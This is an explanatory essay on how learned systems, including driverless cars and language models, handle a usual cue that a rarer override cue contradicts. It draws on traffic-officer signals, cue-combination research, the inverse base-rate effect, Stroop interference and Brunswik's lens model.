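# How learned systems resolve conflicting cues when normal signals are temporarily overridden

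## What does it mean for a normal signal to be overridden?

A car approaches a junction where the light is green. A police officer standing in the junction points at the driver, then raises a palm. The driver should stop, although the right response to that green light is almost always to go. The light is working normally, and the driver should obey it again once the officer leaves. While the officer directs traffic, the officer's signal *overrides* the light, which means it takes priority over a signal that is normally right.

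Traffic law specifies which signals override others. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty that makes countries' road rules more uniform, traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority, and an authorised official directing traffic takes precedence over lights, signs, road markings and the traffic rules themselves. Similarly, the California provision that FindLaw reproduces requires drivers to obey the signal that applies to them "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", with further exceptions for emergencies. A person can apply such a rule after reading it once, but a machine that learns from examples may keep following the light because its examples contain many green lights and very few officers.

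A *learned system* is any system whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on examples or feedback. Examples include the software of a driverless car and a language model, which is a program that learns to produce text by training on a large body of text. A *cue* is any observable feature that carries information about the right answer or action. The *habitual cue* is the one that is usually present and usually right, and that the system has come to rely on. At the junction, this is the light. The *override cue* is rarer and should take precedence over the habitual cue while it is in force. Here, it is the officer's hand.

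A *conflict case* is one in which the two cues require different responses. An officer directing traffic does not always create one. If the officer waves cars through on green, a driver who looks only at the light still does the right thing. There is also no conflict if a power cut has put out the lights, because the driver has no habitual cue to follow.

### The junction in numbers

Suppose that the lights at a junction are green or red equally often. In 1 crossing in 100 an officer is present. The officer always contradicts the light, stopping traffic on green and waving it on at red, and the officer is always right. Over 10,000 crossings this gives:

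| Light | Officer | Correct response | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Absent | Go | 4,950 |
| Red | Absent | Stop | 4,950 |
| Green | Signals stop | Stop | 50 |
| Red | Waves traffic on | Go | 50 |

A system that only follows the traffic light is right in 9,900 of 10,000 crossings, or 99%, but wrong in all 100 where an officer's signal conflicts with the light. A system that always obeys the officer but misreads one light in a hundred when no officer is there makes 99 mistakes, none of them involving an officer. The two systems have almost the same overall accuracy, so that measure can't distinguish them.

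The 1 in 100 figure is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and real officers sometimes agree with the light. But the example is realistic in making overrides occasional and temporary. The Honolulu Police Department (2019) has its officers direct traffic at collisions and fires, and during power outages, bad weather and special events such as parades.

### Four steps in a correct response

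To respond correctly to the officer, a system has to recognise the override cue, determine that it is valid and addressed to the system, follow it instead of the light, and go back to following the light when the override ends. It can fail at any of these steps.

Recognition means detecting the cue and understanding it. This is harder than spotting a raised hand, because an officer's signal is a movement. The California Highway Patrol teaches its officers to point at the driver with arm and index finger while looking straight at them, then turn the palm towards the driver and hold it there until the vehicle has stopped. A single video frame from the start of that sequence would show only a person pointing. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), which deals with the gestures of Chinese traffic police, describes further demands on a vehicle. The vehicle has to interpret continuous video rather than pre-cut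 clips, using only past frames, and its reading should not flicker between commands as the officer's arms pass through intermediate poses.

When a car's software labels the officer as a pedestrian and the car therefore drives through the green light, the error is a *recognition failure*. In the pilot tests of *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), general-purpose models that can process both images and text did not interpret moving traffic gestures from vision alone reliably enough for safety-critical use. However, *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites an independent review that found that certain commercial robotaxis can now respond to police gestures. People also fail to recognize signals. The California Highway Patrol warns officers against inventing their own because most drivers will ignore a signal they do not understand.

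An apparent override may not be valid. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. A system that obeys such a person makes a *false override*: it abandons the habitual cue when no valid override is in force. A uniform helps to establish validity but does not settle it. The California Highway Patrol's *The Objectives of Traffic Direction* (2019) states that, under state law, drivers must comply with a lawful direction from a uniformed peace officer on duty, but must also obey an authorised road worker who is controlling traffic around construction.

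False overrides can easily cause more errors than obeying real ones prevents. Suppose a system obeys every real officer at the example junction, but in 2 of every 100 ordinary crossings it mistakes a bystander for an officer and does the opposite of what the light requires. It makes 198 errors in 10,000 crossings, about twice as many as the system that ignores officers.

A valid signal may be meant for someone else. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, an arm stretched out horizontally stops drivers whose path would cut across the line of the arm. An arm raised upright stops everybody except drivers who can no longer stop safely and, at an intersection, drivers who are already on it. The official guide *Signals by authorised persons* shows that British police use different stop signals for traffic approaching from the front, from behind and from both directions. Two cars may therefore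 need to respond differently to the same officer at the same moment. A car that stops at a green light because of a gesture meant for cross traffic has made a false override. If it drives on because it takes its own stop signal to be meant for cross traffic, that is a recognition failure, because it has misunderstood the cue.

In a *precedence failure*, the system reads the override cue correctly but gives priority to another cue or goal, which need not be the habitual cue. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes driverless cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on because the software had determined that they might be in the bus's way. To an observer, a precedence failure can look exactly like a recognition failure, but the two need different repairs, and a better camera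 would not have fixed the school bus problem.

The last step is *release*, the return to the habitual cue once the override has ended. A system can release too late, as when a car keeps waiting at a green light after the officer has driven away. This too is a false override, because no override is in force by then. A system that obeys the officer only while the gesture is visible can release too early, because the *Convention on Road Traffic* allows an official to lower the arms after giving the horizontal stop signal. The officer may also drop out of view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a robotaxi recall that followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Often no separate signal marks the end of an override. Officers in Honolulu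 direct traffic until they have solved the problem or a temporary device can take over, and drivers have to infer from the scene that the override has ended.

### Overrides, spurious cues and permanent changes

A cue that a system relies on can also give the wrong answer without being overridden, because it may never have deserved trust. Machine learning researchers call such a cue *spurious*. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the usual intuition, which is that the cue is useful in the training data but unreliable in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan that carried no information about the patient's lungs,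 and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when its cue stops being reliable.

"Spurious" has another meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither affects the other, but the relationship is stable and a person could make good use of it. Stability matters more than causation in deciding whether a system should rely on a cue. Some standard examples are therefore less clear-cut than they look. Image classifiers that recognise cows partly by the grass around them, another case in Geirhos and colleagues, are using a real regularity, because cows do mostly stand on grass. They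 go wrong when a cow is on a beach and they give the background more weight than the animal.

An override differs from a permanent change in the environment because the habitual cue will be right again when the override ends. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in September 1967, the habit of keeping left, which had been correct for decades, became wrong overnight and stayed wrong.

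A system that sees only one crossing cannot always tell these situations apart, because in each of them a familiar cue is present and the familiar response is a mistake. The situations differ in how reliable the cue was before that moment and how reliable it is afterwards, and this difference determines the remedy.

The remedy for the metal token is to stop using it as a cue, since a pneumonia detector loses nothing of medical value without it. The same remedy works very badly for the traffic light. A system that ignores the light and obeys only the officer gets all 100 conflict cases right, but it has no cue in the other 9,900 crossings. If it guesses, it is right in about half of them, and its overall accuracy drops from 99% to about 50.5%. Relearning the cue, as Swedish drivers had to do, would be even worse. A system that concluded from the conflict cases that green means stop and red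 means go would be wrong in all 9,900 ordinary crossings.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to make a closely related distinction for text in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing a feature would change the correct label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. If the label is a film reviewer's opinion, the director's name scores low on both. Removing the word "not" often changes the correct label, so the word is necessary, but its effect depends on the rest of the sentence, so it is not sufficient.

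Both probabilities depend on context. At a traffic light with no officer present, green is both necessary and sufficient for "go" to be correct. If an officer is signalling stop, the probability that green is sufficient drops to zero, because turning the light green does not make it right to go.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each kind of feature. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. They then erased information about a chosen feature, step by step, from the model's internal representation. One feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data and that had no bearing on the answer. Erasing it made no significant difference to accuracy. The other was the share of words that the two sentences have in common, which bears on the answer only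 in combination with what the words are and how they are arranged. Accuracy fell sharply once they had largely erased information about this overlap.

The experiment studied a text classifier and not a temporary override, so it supports the point about traffic lights only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because in both cases the system must interpret the cue in combination with something else in the input, and it can't learn that combination without the cue. Joshi and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to rare or unseen combinations that the model has failed to learn, and "green light plus officer" is one such combination.

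### Two examples outside driving

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one item. The farmer can't leave the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings, starting with the goat. If one premise changes and the boat can hold the farmer and all three items, the solution is a single crossing.

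In this version of the river-crossing puzzle, the familiar wording is the habitual cue and the altered sentence about the boat is the override cue. Skimming past that sentence is a recognition failure, while noting that everything fits in the boat and still listing seven crossings is a precedence failure. Forgetting the original puzzle would be a poor remedy, because the next person to ask may well mean the ordinary version.

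The other example is a document that corrects a remembered fact. A language model has learned from its training text who runs a certain company. A user then gives it an announcement, dated after that text, that names a new chief executive, and asks who runs the company. The model's memory is the habitual cue and the announcement is the override cue. Validity matters here, as it does at the junction, because the announcement could be forged or about a different company with a similar name.

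This case also shows that the difference between an override and a permanent change depends on what counts as the cue. The change of chief executive may well be permanent, but the model's cue is its memory as a whole, which is still a good guide to most other questions, including the next one in the same conversation. The model should therefore set its memory aside on this point and keep using it elsewhere. If the developer later trains the model on newer text that includes the appointment, its memory will match the announcement and the two will no longer conflict.

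## How should conflicting cues be combined, and how do people combine them?

A common way to combine two conflicting cues is to average them, giving more weight to the more reliable one. This works very well when both cues measure the same thing. It works badly for a green light and an officer's raised palm, because they don't measure the same thing and "stop" and "go" have no sensible average.

### Averaging cues by their reliability

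Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity. Each reading contains a random error, and the errors are independent and average out to zero. The standard deviation σ describes their typical size, and its square is the variance. If the first reading gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined estimate w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ has a variance of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative with respect to w to zero. This gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², so w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). Dividing top and bottom by σ₁²σ₂² gives a form that also works for more than two cues:

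w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j(1/σ_j²).

The quantity 1/σ² is a cue's reliability, and each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability.

Suppose two instruments have typical errors of 1 and 2. Their reliabilities are then 1 and 0.25, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.8, lower than the more reliable instrument's variance of 1. If the instruments read 10 and 20, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. This value fits neither reading well, since it is two standard deviations from the first and four from the second, using each instrument's own typical error.

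If the errors follow a normal distribution, two instruments measuring the same thing would differ by at least 10 in fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of readings. A gap that large is far more likely to mean that one of them is broken or is measuring something else. But the formula has no term for that possibility, so it gives a variance of 0.8 whether the readings are identical or 10 apart.

People combine sight and touch in roughly this way when the conflict is small. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four observers to judge the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They looked at a three-dimensional image of the ridge, felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb as a solid object would, or did both. To make sight less reliable, the experimenters added random noise to the depth of the dots that made up the image.

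They first measured how well each sense worked alone. Observers could tell two ridges apart by touch when the heights differed by about 8.5%. The threshold for sight rose from 4% with a clear image to 20% with the noisiest. With these thresholds in place of σ, the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest.

The experimenters then created conflicts of up to 6 mm between the seen and felt heights and asked observers to compare these ridges with ones whose two heights agreed. The height at which the two kinds of ridge seemed equal showed how much weight observers gave to each sense. The weights were close to the predictions, and observers were more precise with both senses than with either alone. The noise level changed at random between trials, so observers must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

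None of the observers noticed the conflicts, which never exceeded 11% of the height. Ernst and Banks suggested that a larger discrepancy might lead the nervous system to discount one of the senses.

### Deciding whether the cues share a source

*Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* illustrates why discounting a cue may be necessary with the example of a pedestrian who hears a loud engine while looking at a car across the street. If the noise comes from that car, combining sight and sound locates the car more precisely. If it comes from another car that the pedestrian has not seen yet, averaging the two locations puts that other car in the wrong place.

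Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model that deals with this problem. It starts with a prior probability p that two cues have a common source, and then updates it using the readings:

P(common | readings) = p·L_common / [p·L_common + (1 − p)·L_separate].

L_common is how likely the readings are if they come from one source, and L_separate is how likely they are if they come from separate sources. The model makes one estimate by merging the cues and another by keeping them apart. It then averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability that its assumption about the sources is correct.

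For example, suppose the first of the two instruments reads 10 and there is a 50% prior chance that both measure the same thing. If they don't, the second reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 100 units wide.

| Second reading | Merged estimate | Probability of a common source | Final estimate for the second instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.4 | 0.92 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 11.0 | 0.59 | 12.6 |
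| 20 | 12.0 | 0.0008 | 20.0 |

A gap of 2 is probably noise, so the first instrument shifts the estimate most of the way to the merged value. With a gap of 10, the first instrument has almost no influence.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on a laboratory version of ventriloquism, in which a puppet's moving mouth makes a voice seem to come from the puppet. Nineteen students saw a brief flash and heard a brief burst of noise at the same time. Each came from one of five positions, 5 degrees apart, and the students reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the noise.

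The model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always merges the cues. The fitted errors were about 2 degrees for sight and 9 for hearing, so always merging would have given sight a weight of about 0.95 and moved the perceived location of the sound almost all the way to the flash. The actual shift was much smaller, and it shrank as the distance between flash and sound increased. This change is also gradual in other studies, according to the review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*.

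The model also explains why people in an earlier experiment tended to place a sound too far from a flash when they judged that the two had separate sources. Their estimates of the sound's location varied randomly from trial to trial, and they were more likely to judge the sources separate when the estimate happened to fall farther from the flash. Those trials therefore contained more errors in that direction.

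But a driver at the junction can't decide what to do by causal inference of this kind. Someone who decides that a flash and a sound are unrelated can report a position for each, whereas the driver already knows that the officer and the light are separate and still has to choose between stopping and going.

### Two ways to model an override

In an *outweighing model*, the system adds up the evidence for going and for stopping. The officer counts for more than the light, but the light can still partly offset the officer's signal. The alternative is a *switching model*, in which the officer makes the light irrelevant for as long as the override is in force.

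Suppose going is right with probability 0.99 when the light is green and no override is in force, and with probability 0.02 when the officer is in charge and signals stop. Neither probability is 0 or 1 because the system sometimes misreads a light or a gesture.

An outweighing model can be expressed in odds. The green light gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of going, and the officer gives odds of 49 to 1 against. If going and stopping were equally likely to be right beforehand, and the cues are independent, the combined odds are 99/49, or about 2 to 1 in favour of going. That is a probability of 0.67, so a driver who combined the cues with no extra weighting would go through the junction. The officer's evidence needs more weight for the driver to stop, which is the right response. Counting it twice gives odds of 99/49², and the probability that going is right falls to 0.04.

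The switching model uses a different formula:

P(go) = π·P(go | officer) + (1 − π)·P(go | light).

P(go) is the probability that going is right, and π is the probability that the override is in force. The other two terms are the probability that going is right if the officer is in control and the probability that going is right if the light is in control. If π is 0.7, then P(go) = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.31. As in the model of Körding and colleagues, the system weights the answer for each situation by how probable that situation is.

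Whether the car should go depends on both P(go) and how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly going is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping, the car should go only when P(go) is above 0.9. At 0.31 it should stop, rather than go three times in ten or creep forward at a third of its normal speed. With these numbers, it should stop as soon as π exceeds about 0.09. A system has to estimate π with a detector that can be wrong, so in practice π will rarely be exactly 0 or 1.

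The two models can be hard to distinguish in a simple conflict case, since both predict that the car stops. Their predictions differ when something about the light or the gesture changes. The table gives the probability that going is right under each model. The outweighing model counts the officer's gesture twice, and the switching model assumes that the officer is certainly in charge (π = 1).

| Situation | Outweighing model | Switching model |
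|---|---|---|
| Green light, officer signals stop | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Same, but evidence from the light is stronger (0.9999 for going) | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Red light, officer signals stop | Below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Green light, officer's gesture is unreadable (0.5 for going) | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Under the outweighing model, strong enough evidence from the light can always outweigh the officer's signal, however much weight that signal has. Under the switching model, the light has no effect when the officer is certainly in charge. Even at π = 0.7, a perfectly reliable green light could raise P(go) only to 0.314.

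The two models differ most clearly when the officer's gesture is unreadable. In the outweighing model, a gesture that favours neither response adds no evidence, so the driver follows the green light. In the switching model, the driver knows that the light is not in control but does not know what the officer wants, so the sensible response is to wait, as a careful person would.

The two models also differ in when they return to the normal signal. The outweighing model, as described here, uses only the cues that are present, so it returns too early whenever the gesture ends before the override does. In the switching model, π describes the state of the junction, so it can stay high until there is reason to think the officer has finished.

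The switching model therefore better describes what the traffic rule requires, but experiments on conflicting cues have produced mixed evidence on whether people behave this way.

### When people choose the rare outcome

Medin and Edelson reported in 1988 that people facing conflicting cues often favour the rarer one. In their experiment, participants played a doctor and learned to diagnose invented diseases. Don, Worthy and Livesey (2021), in *Hearing hooves, thinking zebras*, a review of the research that followed, illustrate the design with these symptoms:

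| Symptoms | Disease | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Headache and nausea | Midosis | 3 |
| Headache and fever | Coralgia | 1 |

Participants guessed each patient's disease and then learned the right answer. The original experiment used three sets of symptoms and diseases with this structure. In the test that followed, participants received no feedback, and some patients had new combinations of symptoms.

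The key test patient has both nausea and fever. In training, nausea always meant midosis and fever always meant coralgia, so the two symptoms cancel out. Midosis is the better guess because it is three times as common, yet most people choose coralgia. Psychologists call this preference for the rarer disease the *inverse base-rate effect* (a base rate is how common something is). When Don and colleagues tested a group of 30 people, 72% of the relevant choices were for the rare disease.

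When the patient has only a headache, these people usually choose midosis, the more common disease, so they have not simply ignored disease frequency. The effect has also appeared with frequency ratios from 2:1 to 7:1 and with materials including word associations, abstract shapes and allergic reactions to foods.

*Highlighting* (Kruschke, 2009) sets out the leading explanation, which is based on attention. Participants learn about midosis first because they see it more often, and they associate both headache and nausea with it. When they then see a patient with headache and fever, the headache leads them to guess midosis, but the correct diagnosis is coralgia. To avoid repeating the error, they shift their attention from the headache to the fever, and so learn a strong association between fever and coralgia. When fever later appears with nausea, the fever attracts more attention, so they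 answer coralgia.

Several findings support this account. In three studies, the effect disappeared when the common and rare diseases shared no symptom, which removed the source of the initial error. Don and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked longer at the rare disease's distinctive symptom than at the shared one, but showed no such preference on trials with the common disease.

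The order of learning matters too. In a related design, participants first learn one outcome and later meet the other. When the distinctive cues conflict, they favour the later outcome, and Kruschke found that they do so even when both outcomes are equally frequent overall. Rarity may therefore matter mainly because people learn about rare things later. The result also rules out some simpler models of learning, such as the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which each error adjusts the strength of the links between cues and outcomes. That model predicts either no preference or a preference for the common disease.

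A rival explanation is that people reason by elimination. They know what midosis looks like, and the new patient doesn't match, so they guess the other disease. If this is right, people should also choose the rare disease for a symptom they have never seen. *Mirroring the Inverse Base-Rate Effect* found this in two experiments, but a later experiment that Don and colleagues review found the opposite preference. Elimination also fails to explain why the effect requires the diseases to share a symptom, since a patient with nausea and fever would be just as unfamiliar if the diseases shared none.

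Some evidence still points to reasoning of this general kind. *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* used brain imaging to study which cues people process during a conflict. According to Don and colleagues, when participants chose the rare outcome, the common outcome's cue produced stronger activity, as expected if they were noticing a mismatch with the common case. Another imaging study found more activity for the rare cue, in regions that researchers associate with prediction errors.

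People's own explanations do not establish why they favour the rare disease. Don and colleagues gave their 30 participants a written summary of the task, including how often each disease occurred, and asked which disease they had chosen. Fifteen of the 19 people who had clearly favoured the rare disease said they had chosen the common one. Only one participant described reasoning by elimination. Seeing the frequencies written down seems to lead people to the sensible answer, even when experiencing them did not.

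Another possibility is that rare cues attract attention because they are unfamiliar. Novelty alone can't explain why people choose the common disease for a headache, but *Attention biases in the inverse base-rate effect* (Chen, Don and Livesey, 2023) describes a model in which a cue gets more attention if it is unexpected and if it strongly predicts some outcome. Errors still change what the model learns about each cue but do not directly redirect its attention. The model accounted surprisingly well for the main findings, which weakens the case for error-driven attention.

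These attention-based accounts all make it plausible that distraction could weaken the inverse base-rate effect. Dome and Wills (2025), in *Better generalization through distraction?*, tested this in two experiments with 72 and 160 participants. On each trial, distracted participants heard six digits, made their diagnosis, and then had to recall which digit had followed a particular one (Psychonomic Society, *Don’t think too much … it might make you irrational*). With a five-second limit on each response, the distracted group showed no inverse base-rate effect, while the undistracted group did. Without the time limit, the result for the distracted group was inconclusive.

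An earlier study distracted people only during the final test and still found the effect. Dome and Wills also distracted people during learning, when the shift of attention would first occur. That may explain why the results differed, although the tasks differed in other ways too. A newer model of rapid attention shifts also fitted Dome and Wills's data better than Kruschke's did, so attention may still explain the effect even if Kruschke's model, the best-known mathematical version of that explanation, is wrong.

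The effect does not appear in every kind of learning. In *Fuse to be used*, Harmon and Kapatsinski (2016) taught 108 people a miniature language for describing where a creature was. "bes NOUN mik" meant the creature was above a table, and "NOUN zon mik" meant it was below. One construction appeared 60 times and the other 20. The researchers then put "bes" and "zon" in the same sentence.

Overall, learners chose the common and rare meanings equally often. Their choices depended on word order, and they tended to follow the first word, "bes", whether it was common or rare. A second experiment with 29 people left out the shared word "mik" and gave a similar result. Harmon and Kapatsinski suggest that early words have an advantage in sentence processing, and that English speakers expect a word for "above" or "below" to come before the noun.

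This is a limit on the effect, but it is not strong evidence against the attention-based explanation, which requires the shared cue to suggest the common outcome and so cause errors on rare trials. In the first experiment, "mik" without "bes" or "zon" did not favour either meaning, and the second experiment had no shared cue. The study does show that a cue's position can matter more than its rarity.

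For overrides, the training trials are more relevant than the famous test. The headache is like the green light in that it usually goes with one response, but a second cue can make another response correct. People learn these cases well because, according to the attention-based account, errors draw their attention to the cue that makes the difference. But the rare cases make up a quarter of training, whereas at the example junction an officer is present for only 1 green light in 100.

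The test with nausea and fever, by contrast, involves no override, because nothing in training gives fever priority over nausea. A system with the same tendency might obey officers more often, but it might also make false overrides by following other rare and striking cues that have no authority.

### When the habitual cue interferes

In the Stroop task, people know which cue has priority. They see a colour word, such as "red" printed in green, and are told to name the colour of the print and disregard the word, which they read out of habit. They usually answer correctly, but they are slower and make more errors when the word and the colour conflict (*incongruent* trials) than when they match (*congruent* trials).

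If the instructions made the word completely irrelevant, as in a switching model with π = 1, the word would not affect response times. The interference shows that it still has some influence, so although people's final answers look like switching, their response times suggest that the two cues are still competing.

The interference is larger when conflict is rare. In Schmidt (2023), *Is conflict adaptation adaptive?*, the difference between incongruent and congruent trials is greater in lists where 75% of trials are congruent than in lists where only 25% are. This is called the *proportion-congruent effect*. The mostly congruent lists resemble the situation of a driver who rarely meets an officer.

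The usual explanation is that people adjust their control over attention. According to conflict-monitoring theory, each conflict leads them to concentrate more on the colour and less on the word. When conflicts are rare, they relax this control, and the word interferes more on the next incongruent trial. The theory also explains why the word interferes less right after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one.

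Schmidt favours the simpler explanation that people learn how well each word predicts the response. If 75% of trials are congruent, the word "green" usually comes with the answer "green". People learn to prepare that answer when they see the word, which helps on congruent trials and hurts on the others. This *contingency-learning* explanation requires only the ordinary ability to learn associations, with no mechanism for detecting conflict.

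Schmidt also argues that relaxing control would be a poor strategy, because reading the word helps much less on congruent trials than it hurts on incongruent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it speeds up responses by 20 milliseconds on congruent trials and slows them by 100 on incongruent ones. In a list with 75% congruent trials, reading the word would slow responses by 10 milliseconds on average, so people would do better to keep concentrating on the colour. This does not prove that conflict monitoring is absent, because people may have mechanisms that work badly in the laboratory but well elsewhere. Schmidt accepts that both processes could exist together.

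If control explains the Stroop results, a driver who has recently dealt with any conflict, such as a road worker's stop sign, might respond better to an officer's stop signal at a green light. If people have instead learned a specific link between green and going, they may need experience of stopping at green lights. Stroop experiments cannot show which kind of experience would work on the road.

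Practice and time pressure also affect whether a habit wins. In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, Oh and Collins had students learn which keys to press at different places in a maze, with either 200 or 600 trials of practice. The students then learned a second context in which the correct keys for two places were swapped. In the final test the contexts alternated at random, and a coloured figure at the start of each trial showed which applied. The colour then disappeared, so the students had to remember it.

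Between half a second and one second into the response period, students who had practised for 600 trials were more biased towards the old keys than those who had practised for 200. After two and a half seconds, the difference had almost disappeared. The sample was fairly small because the researchers excluded about half the participants, mostly for inattention or not following the task.

Oh and Collins modelled the choices as a weighted mixture of what people had learned in the two contexts. Their model is close to the formula with π, but it mixes the learned values of actions, and its weight changes during the response. If the model is right, a person can know that the usual rule does not apply and still make the habitual response when there is only a second to act.

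## What does the lens model reveal about a rare but decisive cue?

Psychologists often use Egon Brunswik's *lens model* to measure how much a judge relies on each cue and whether that reliance is justified. The model treats cues as a lens through which people infer something they can't observe directly. In *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers. A skyscraper's actual height is the *true state*, which Brunswik called the criterion. The number of floors and the height of nearby buildings are cues, and the tourist's guess is the *judgement*.

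The *ecological validity* of a cue is how well it predicts the true state. *Cue utilisation* is how much weight the judge gives the cue. Lens model studies usually measure both with correlations or regression weights over all cases, and the judge does well when the two match. The judge can also be a learned system. At the junction, the true state is the correct action and the judgement is what the car does.

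### The lens model equation

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the standard mathematical form. The analyst lists the cues and fits two linear models, one that predicts the true state from the cues and one that predicts the judgements from the same cues. Then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

- r_a, or *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgements and the true state.
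- R_e is the correlation between the true state and the linear model's prediction of it. It measures how predictable the environment is from the listed cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgements and the linear model's prediction of them. Psychologists read it as the judge's consistency.
- G, or *matching*, is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the environment does.
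- C is the correlation between the two models' errors, or *residuals*.

The equation holds because each linear model splits its target into a predicted part and a residual that is uncorrelated with every listed cue. The agreement between judge and world is therefore the agreement between the predicted parts plus the agreement between the residuals. If the true state and the judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²).

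Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 task environments from 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, G 0.81, R_e 0.79 and R_s 0.80. C averaged only 0.05, so nearly all of people's measured accuracy came from the linear part of the equation. These averages are rough. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argue that earlier meta-analyses did not correct properly for differences in study design.

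### The officer as a listed cue

At the example junction, let go be +1 and stop be −1. The light is then +1 or −1, and the officer's signal is +1 or −1 when an officer is present and 0 otherwise. The correct action is

light + 2 × officer.

With no officer, this equals the light's value. When an officer stops traffic on green, it equals 1 − 2 = −1, which means the car should stop. The two cues together predict the correct action perfectly, so R_e = 1.

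Yet the officer's signal has a correlation of only 0.1 with the correct action, compared with 0.98 for the light. The signal is 0 in 99 crossings out of 100, so it can account for very little of the variation between going and stopping. The standardised regression weights show a similar gap. Each is the original weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its cue and divided by that of the outcome. The light and the correct action both have a standard deviation of 1, and the officer's signal has one of 0.1, so the standardised weights are 1 for the light and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the officer.

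These numbers fairly describe the variation across all crossings, where the light matters five times as much as the officer. That ranking does not hold at crossings with an officer, where the light should have no effect on the decision.

A system that is blind to the officer still scores high on this scale. Its judgements always match the light, so R_s = 1, G = 0.98 and r_a = 0.98. Its score rises as overrides become rarer. If an officer is present in a fraction q of crossings and always contradicts the light, the officer's correlation with the correct action is √q and the blind system's achievement is 1 − 2q. With one officer in 10,000 crossings, the correlation is 0.01 and the achievement is 0.9998. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases as they naturally occur, and a modest sample of that kind might contain no officers.

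The formula for the correct action also works only because this officer always contradicts the light. If the officer waved cars through on green, the sum would be 3. A switching model avoids this problem, but a linear model does not, because it gives each cue the same weight in every case. Scholten and colleagues make a similar but broader criticism that a single set of weights cannot show how a judge's use of cues changes over time.

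### Leaving the officer off the list

An analyst may have no record of the officers, or may not realise that they matter. If the analyst lists only the light as a cue, R_e falls to 0.98, because the light can't predict the correct action in the 100 conflict cases. The table compares four systems on that basis. G is 1 for all of them, since every prediction depends on the light alone.

| System | R_s | C | Linear part | Residual part | r_a |
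|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the light only | 1.00 | Undefined | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Obeys officers, otherwise follows the light | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Ignores officers and disobeys the light at random in 1% of crossings | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Obeys officers, but sees one who isn't there in 2% of ordinary crossings | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The obedient system makes no mistakes, but it is less consistent, as measured by R_s, than the system that only follows the light. It has the same G, R_e and R_s as the system that disobeys the light at random. The two systems differ only in C, so all of the obedient system's skill with overrides appears in the residual part.

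C can be positive even when the overrides do more harm than good. The system in the last row makes about twice as many errors as one that only follows the light, but its C is 0.57 because the cases where it departs from the light include all those where it should.

In studies of people, C can differ from zero because the analyst omitted a cue or because the judge combined the cues non-linearly. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The average was also higher when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). This suggests that experts and people who look for their own cues use information the analyst has not listed.

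The benefit seems small. With the experts' average values, the equation gives a residual part of about 0.06 and a linear part of about 0.42, although multiplying averages is only a rough guide. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) had concluded in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the residual part of people's judgements was unrelated to accuracy. Many laboratory studies could not have found otherwise, because the experimenters generated the true state from the listed cues plus noise, leaving no hidden cue to discover.

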